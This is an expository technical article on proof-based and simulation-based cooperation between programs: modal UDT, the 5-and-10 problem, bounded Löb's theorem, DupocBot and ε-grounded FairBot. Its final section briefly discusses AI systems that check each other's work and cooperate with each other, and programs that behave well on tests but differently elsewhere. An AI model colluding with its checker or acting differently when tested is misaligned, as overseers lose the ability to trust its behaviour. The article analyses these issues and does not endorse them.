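In the 5-and-10 problem the outcomes, from best to worst, are getting 10 and getting 5. The result by level depends on which action the agent examines first:

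| Examined first | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | takes 5 | takes 10 | takes 10 |
| 10 | takes 10 | takes 10 | takes 10 |

Suppose the agent examines 5 before 10. It first checks whether PA proves "if I take 5, I get 10", which amounts to "I do not take 5". At level 0 every boxed formula is true, so the agent takes 5. From level 1 onwards this check fails, because the agent took 5 at level 0. The agent then checks whether PA proves "if I take 10, I get 10". PA does, so the agent takes 10.

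The original agent took 5 if PA proved that it would, which made the proof self-fulfilling. Modal UDT takes 5 if PA proves that it won't, so such a proof would make its own conclusion false. Abram Demski observed in the same discussion that the procedure contains a kind of chicken rule. If PA proves that the agent will not take an action, it also proves that the action leads to the best outcome, which gives the agent a reason to take it.

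If the agent examines 10 first, it takes 10 at every level, so PA proves that it takes 10. PA then also proves the spurious sentence "if I take 5, I get 10", but this does no harm because the agent has already chosen 10. An early version of cousin_it's post said that modal UDT makes spurious implications unprovable, and Fallenstein used this case to correct it. The corrected claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious proofs. This holds because if PA proves that the agent does not take some action, it also proves that this action implies the best outcome. The search therefore succeeds at the best outcome, with this action or an earlier one, and the agent gets that outcome because PA proves only true sentences.

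### Fair problems and "evil" problems

No agent can do well if the universe punishes it for its source code, so a reasonable standard covers only problems where the outcome depends on the action taken. A decision problem P is provably extensional if GL proves

(a↔b) → (P(a)↔P(b)),

where a and b are lists of letters for the actions of two agents. This says that agents who act alike get the same outcome. It holds whenever the letters for the agent's actions occur only outside boxes, as in the 5-and-10 problem.

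Even on these problems, no modal decision theory always does best. The argument comes from the LessWrong user drnickbone, and Fallenstein put it into modal form. For any such theory T, there is an "evil" problem in which the agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the same action that T takes on this problem, and the best outcome otherwise. The definition is circular, but T's formulas are modalized, so the fixed point theorem supplies a closed formula for each of T's actions. T therefore gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes some other action gets the best. The problem is provably extensional, because the agent's own action occurs only outside boxes and T's action is a fixed part of the problem.

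It is debatable how much this counts against T. A rival that wins by reasoning must first work out what T does, so it must compute for longer than T. A copy of T told the rival's choice could do just as well. On this view, the evil problem contains a question slightly too hard for T and shows no flaw in how T decides. The constant program wins without computing anything, but only because someone picked the constant to suit the problem.

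Randomizing does not remove the difficulty either. An agent can do better on the two-action version if the universe cannot observe the agent's coin flips. But drnickbone also described a problem with N actions in which the reward goes to whichever action T is least likely to take, and T takes that action with probability at most 1/N.

### The optimality theorem

Fallenstein proved that supplying the missing knowledge helps with the evil problem: for every provably extensional problem, there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom. GL can handle this axiom in the same way as the consistency axioms of PA+n.

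For each action i, let f(i) be the outcome a program gets if it always takes i. Let φ be the conjunction of these facts.

1. If the agent takes i, it acts like the program that always takes i, so by extensionality it gets the same outcome.
2. Together with φ, this proves "if I take i, I get f(i)" for every action i.
3. Let the best of the outcomes f(i) be j. The search must stop by the time it has gone through the actions for j.
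4. Suppose it stops at some action and outcome. The implication it has proved is true, because φ and the axioms of PA are true. The agent therefore gets that outcome, which is j or better.
5. No action gives anything better than j, so the agent gets j.

Step 4 allows for spurious proofs. The agent may stop at a different action than a reader would expect, but it still gets the best outcome.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* strengthens the theorem, following a suggestion from a commenter named Paul. Modal UDT does at least as well as a rival decision theory on a provably extensional problem if its axioms are true and prove which action the rival takes and what outcome it gets. The axioms don't have to prove what all the other actions would lead to. The proof is the same, with the rival's action and outcome in place of the best ones.

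Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the special axioms are unnecessary. The formula φ is closed and true, so it holds at every level from some n onwards, and PA+n proves it. So for every provably extensional problem, there is an n such that modal UDT succeeds if it searches in PA+m for any m ≥ n. The result also holds for a version that uses the explicit chicken rule.

The evil problem for modal UDT itself illustrates this. Call the two actions 1 and 2, and let the agent examine 1 first. The PA version always gets the second-best outcome, so PA can prove that an action leads to the best outcome only by proving that the agent does not take it. At level 0 the agent takes 1. At level 1 it takes 2, because it did not take 2 at level 0. From level 2 onwards there is no proof that either action leads to the best outcome, so the search moves on to the second-best outcome and the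 agent takes 1. PA+2 proves that the PA version takes 1, and hence that taking 2 gives the best outcome, so modal UDT with PA+2 takes 2 and gets the best outcome.

But every version, including the PA+2 version, has an evil problem of its own. The n required by the theorem can depend on the problem, and no single n is enough for every problem.

### Universes that predict by proof

Extensionality is a strong condition. It holds when the universe simply runs the agent, but it can fail when the universe acts on proofs about the agent, as FairBot does with its opponent. Two small universes show that the theorem does not extend to such cases. Each has a good and a bad outcome, and the agent either does a or doesn't:

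- In the first universe, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent does a.
- In the second, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent does not do a.

A program that always does a succeeds in the first, and one that never does a succeeds in the second. No modal decision theory succeeds in both. At level 0 every boxed formula is true, so a decision theory takes the same action at level 0 in both universes. If it does a at level 0, then "PA proves that the agent does not do a" is false from level 1 onwards, so the outcome in the second universe is bad. If it does not do a at level 0, it fails in the first universe by the same argument.

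Stronger predictors do not change this. If both universes search for proofs in PA+n, the outcome is good in both at levels 0 to n, so the decision theory again gives the same action in both at level n. That action rules out the good outcome in one universe at every later level.

Modal UDT also does badly in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor fills the second box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. If the agent examines taking one box first, the calculation gives:

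| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes | one box | both | both | one box | default |
| Second box | full | full | empty | empty | empty |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 or $1,000 |

By level 4 each action has led to several different payoffs, so PA proves no implication from an action to a payoff, and the agent takes its default action. The second box is empty whatever the default is. A program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000. If modal UDT searches in PA+n instead, the same pattern appears n levels later.

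The same equations describe a Prisoner's Dilemma against FairBot, with cooperation in place of taking one box and FairBot's cooperation in place of the full box. The four payoffs are ranked in the same order. Modal UDT therefore fails to get FairBot to cooperate, although another FairBot succeeds.

### When the proofs mislead without warning

In these cases the agent at least lacks the proofs it needs. Fallenstein found a problem where it seems to have them all and still chooses badly. Taking 5 gives 5. Taking 10 gives 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take 10, in which case it gives 0. A program that always takes 10 gets 10, since PA proves no false sentence about it. If modal UDT examines 10 first, the levels are:

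| | Level 0 | Level 1 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| PA proves that the agent does not take 10 | true | false |
| Agent takes | 10 | 5 |
| Payoff | 0 | 5 |

The agent takes 10 only at level 0, where it gets 0, so PA proves "if I take 10, I get 0". PA does not prove that the agent avoids 10, so Fallenstein's earlier correction does not cover this implication. PA proves exactly one outcome for each action, and nothing in the proofs indicates a problem.

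The evil problem is less troubling in this respect because it compares T with a different program. If T itself had acted differently, the copy of T inside the problem would have done so too, and T would still have received the second-best outcome. In the problem with 5 and 10, the agent itself seems able to do better by taking 10, but its proofs give the wrong answer about what would happen if it did. Searching in PA+1 solves the problem if the agent examines 10 first. If it examines 5 first, the calculation by levels shows that it takes 5 when searching in PA+n, for every n.

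### From proofs to probabilities

These agents lack a satisfactory account of what would happen if they took an action that they provably do not take. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) calls such an account a theory of logical counterfactuals and treats it, along with choosing policies instead of single actions, as a promising direction for research. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, also by Soares and Fallenstein, discusses two approaches, proof search and graphical models. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical counterfactuals among the major open problems.

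Some later work drops the requirement of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time. Earlier work on this question used agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion. Löb's theorem was an obstacle because it prevents such an agent from proving in general that whatever its successor proves is true. Stuart Armstrong had noted that agents who reason with probabilities do not face this obstacle. The paper sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

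Probabilities alone do not solve the 5-and-10 problem, since an agent certain of its own action still faces the 0/0 difficulty. Demski suggested in the discussion of cousin_it's post that the chicken rule is still useful for such agents, because it keeps them from proving in advance which action they will take.

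## Cooperation with limited computation: bounded proofs and simulation

FairBot, PrudentBot and modal UDT all search through infinitely many proofs. If PA doesn't prove the sentence they are looking for, the search never ends, and no general method can detect when this will happen, so no computer can run these agents. A runnable version has to stop searching at some point, and it isn't obvious that cooperation based on Löb's theorem still works with this limit.

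Critch (2016) studied a FairBot that checks only proofs up to length k, its proof budget, and defects if none shows that the opponent cooperates. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, named this program DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues write it as DupocBot(k). CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, also has a bounded version.

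The budget can change the outcome even in a trivial match. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters, but CupodBot(10⁹) finds a proof and defects.

A limit on proof length also interferes with the derivability conditions. Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of length at most k". If A→B and A each have a proof of length k, joining them gives a proof of B about twice as long, which may exceed the limit. Internal necessitation has the same problem, since a proof that some proof exists can be longer than the proof itself. The usual argument for Löb's theorem uses both conditions, so a bounded version must track proof lengths.

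### Löb's theorem with a proof budget

Critch's theorem, published in a journal in 2019, does this. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, it concerns a formula φ[k] about a number k:

**Bounded Löb theorem.** Suppose that for some k₁ the proof system proves "for every k > k₁, □ₖφ[k]→φ[k]". Then there is a k₂ such that for every k > k₂, φ[k] has a proof of length at most k.

The proof system must be able to express every computable function and write the number k in about log k symbols. It must also be able to verify a proof of length n with another proof that isn't much longer. Critch assumed that the length of the verifying proof is at most proportional to n, but a polynomial bound in n is enough.

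The argument follows Löb's, with a second, much smaller budget g(k) = (log k)².

1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ[k] that is provably equivalent to □_g(k) ψ[k]→φ[k].
2. Suppose ψ[k] has a proof of length at most g(k). The system can verify this proof, which gives a proof of □_g(k) ψ[k]. Together the two proofs yield φ[k]. The total length is polynomial in log k, so it is below k once k is large.
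3. The system can carry out step 2 itself. For all large k, it therefore proves □_g(k) ψ[k]→□ₖφ[k]. With the hypothesis of the theorem this gives □_g(k) ψ[k]→φ[k], which is equivalent to ψ[k].
4. Step 3 is a single proof that covers all large k. Applying it to a particular k takes only about log k more symbols, so ψ[k] has a proof shorter than g(k).
5. By step 2, φ[k] has a proof shorter than k.

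Let φ[k] be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If this sentence has a proof of length at most k, DupocBot(k) finds the proof and cooperates. The system can prove that this implication holds for every k, so the theorem applies, and two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate whenever k is large enough.

It is not known how large k must be, and Levine (2026) lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem in *Math for AI Safety*. He writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how much proof search is enough for cooperation, whereas the current argument shows only that cooperation is possible. As a first step, he suggests running a bounded proof search in a weak system for two specific programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

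Levine also reports a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol found the gap in July 2026 while checking a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. The original theorem allows any budget function f(k) that grows fast enough, but Levine now says the theorem requires "internal domination". This most likely means that the proof system itself must prove that f(k) eventually exceeds the lengths in step 2, because the system has to make that comparison in step 3. On that reading, the gap matters little for DupocBot, whose budget is k itself, since PA proves that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k.

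### DupocBot against CupodBot

Duclaux and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for a specific proof system, S, and checked the proof in Lean. S is PA with two extra constants, one for "cooperate" and one for "defect", and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

Their formalization has about 159,000 lines. About 96,000 of them prove the efficiency condition on verifying proofs, with a degree-16 polynomial bound instead of Critch's linear one. Like Critch's theorem, theirs proves that a threshold exists but does not give its value.

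They also settled, for S, the match between DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k), which Critch and colleagues had listed as an open problem. With unlimited searches, the calculation by levels gives the outcome. Let p stand for DupocBot's cooperation and q for CupodBot's, so that p↔□q and q↔¬□¬p. At level 0, p is true and q is false. From level 1 onwards, p is false and q is true, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

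This calculation doesn't settle the bounded match. Without a budget, DupocBot defects because PA has no proof at all that CupodBot cooperates. With a budget, the whole match is a finite computation, so S proves its outcome if the proof can be long enough. The question is whether some proof of at most k symbols shows that CupodBot cooperates, and lengths of shortest proofs are notoriously hard to pin down. Duclaux and colleagues avoid estimating them by using a symmetry:

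1. Take any proof in S and exchange the constants for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout. The result is again a proof in S, with the same length.
2. Exchanging the two actions in DupocBot's code, including in the sentence it searches for, turns it into CupodBot, and vice versa.
3. The exchange therefore turns the match into the same match with the players' places reversed. Whatever DupocBot does, CupodBot does the opposite.
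4. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

The result holds for every k, but it depends on how Duclaux and colleagues built S. If S had an axiom that "cooperate" is 0, step 1 would fail, because exchanging the two constants would turn this axiom into a false statement. S also refers to programs by code numbers, and an ordinary numeral stays the same under the exchange. They therefore used names containing the constants, so that the exchange turns a name for DupocBot into a name for CupodBot.

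The formalization also corrected an error by Critch and colleagues, who had stated that their program DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Write p for "DIMCID defects" and q for "the opponent defects". The sentence it tries to prove is then equivalent to p∨q. A proof of p is easily extended to a proof of p∨q, and proving p∨q makes DIMCID defect, so p is true if it is provable. By the bounded Löb theorem, DIMCID defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, once its budget is large enough.

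### Proving that a search has failed

Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether one program can prove, within its budget, that another program's search fails.

Such a proof can't always fit within the budget. Consider a program that searches, with budget k, for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. S proves only true sentences, so the search fails and the program defects. Suppose that whenever a search with budget k failed, S had a proof of length at most k that it failed and that the resulting action followed. Then S would have a proof of length at most k that this program defects, and the search would have found it, which contradicts its failure.

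This argument rules out a general guarantee but leaves particular cases open. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof that its opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot(k) its search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot(k) cooperates in return only if it can prove in at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates. That proof has to establish that a search with the same budget k failed.

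Duclaux and colleagues connect these cases to a question about consistency. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of length at most n ends in a contradiction". S proves Con(n) for each n, since there are only finitely many proofs to check. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof can't be shorter than some fixed positive power of n, but it is not known whether S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. If DupocBot(k) can prove that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates, then S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols.

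PrudentBot runs into the same problem when it checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. In the unbounded case, the extra axiom of PA+1 solves it. In the bounded case, S already proves every Con(n), and the obstacle is the length of the proofs. All the programs search in S, so they can't switch to a stronger theory and can only search for longer. A second proof system with the consistency of S as an axiom would make these proofs short, but it would lie outside the framework. The bounded PrudentBot cooperates with its own copy and with DupocBot if the proofs of failure fit the budget, and defects against both if they don't.

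### Simulating the opponent

In Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), programs run each other instead of searching for proofs. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids endless mutual simulation by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the opponent's move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

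When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another with probability 1−ε. The chance of more than n runs is (1−ε)ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the process ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate.

Whether this is an equilibrium depends on ε. Under the payoffs used above for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating. Suppose one player switches to a program that cooperates with probability q against ε-grounded FairBot. The simulated program has the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability q. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε+(1−ε)q, and the player who switched expects

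3(ε+(1−ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2−3ε)q.

If ε is below 2/3, this is largest at q = 1, where it equals 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation. At ε = 2/3 every q gives 2, and above that defection pays better. A smaller ε leaves less to gain from defecting but requires more simulation:

| ε | Average number of runs | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.03 |

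Unlike DupocBot, ε-grounded FairBot is exploitable, since it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. But its running time is known, while DupocBot's depends on a threshold that nobody has computed. If DupocBot tries every string of up to k symbols, as in the pseudocode by Critch and colleagues, its running time also grows exponentially with k. They reply that a verifier can be more efficient than mutual simulation if it first tries hypotheses that might cut short the loop of programs reasoning about each other.

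The two approaches are compatible. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) considers a FairBot that searches for proofs, playing against a program that simulates it. Let A be "FairBot cooperates" and B be "the simulating program cooperates". FairBot's definition gives □B→A, and A→B holds because the simulating program either cooperates anyway or copies FairBot. Hence □B→B, so B is provable by Löb's theorem and both programs cooperate.

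PrudentBot needs changing because ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1−ε. Oesterheld has PrudentBot accept any opponent that provably defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1−ε and ε is at most 2/3, FairBot, the modified PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another, and every pair of them is an equilibrium. The proofs mostly ignore limits on proof length, so the difficulty about failed searches still applies to the bounded case, particularly for PrudentBot.

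Simulation has limits in other games. Tennenholtz showed that programs that compare source code can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee alone. Oesterheld's construction reached only some of these outcomes in two-player games and did not cover games with three or more players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) generalize it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They show that simulating programs can match Tennenholtz's result if they share a source of random numbers. Without one, they reach more outcomes than Oesterheld's original program, but not all of Tennenholtz's.

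### Would any of this apply to real AI systems?

Cooper and colleagues object that it may be difficult or impossible for a proof-based program to prove anything about its opponent's output if the opponent is a large neural network. DupocBot would then defect. Simulation avoids this difficulty because a program can run a network without understanding it, but the program needs the opponent's weights and enough computing power to run them repeatedly.

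Both approaches also assume that the code a program reads is the code that will actually play. Suppose instead that each player can always substitute a program that takes a different action but looks the same to the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the equilibrium outcomes in which neither player randomizes are then exactly those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program's behaviour gives only partial protection, since a player can submit a program that behaves well on the test inputs and differently elsewhere. A program that can distinguish a simulation from the real game would undermine ε-grounded FairBot in the same way.

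Programs may still cooperate when they have only partial information about each other. In a 2023 model by Oesterheld and others, each program observes only a number measuring how similar the two programs are. Duclaux and colleagues instead give each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. The program cooperates if the opponents with which it would cooperate have a total probability of at least α, so a higher α makes it more cautious.

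They tested this with eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. They measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. They varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 for each of nine values of α. For each combination, they computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common.

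Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With α = 0.8 and information based on the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 there was also a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With α = 0.5 the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the information was based on similarity of code. With α = 1 cooperation required full transparency. Such cooperation can be undesirable, for instance between AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work.

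The sharp threshold depends on an assumption about the open question of failed searches, which affects two of DupocBot's matches in this set. The main results assume that proofs of failure don't fit the budget. Under the opposite assumption, populations still reach full cooperation when transparency is high, but there is no single threshold. DupocBot also did not search for proofs in the experiment. An exhaustive search would be impractical, so the match outcomes come from theorems about the programs.

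Language models may make the search for proofs more practical. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code for Duclaux and colleagues over about two months, while the human authors designed the definitions and statements. But those proofs concern programs only a few lines long. Levine points to logical induction for cases where no proof about an opponent is available yet. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as a slower process finds proofs, so an agent could use it to estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues expect research into how neural networks work internally to help identify the features of a model that let other agents predict its behaviour, but they have tested their framework only on small programs.
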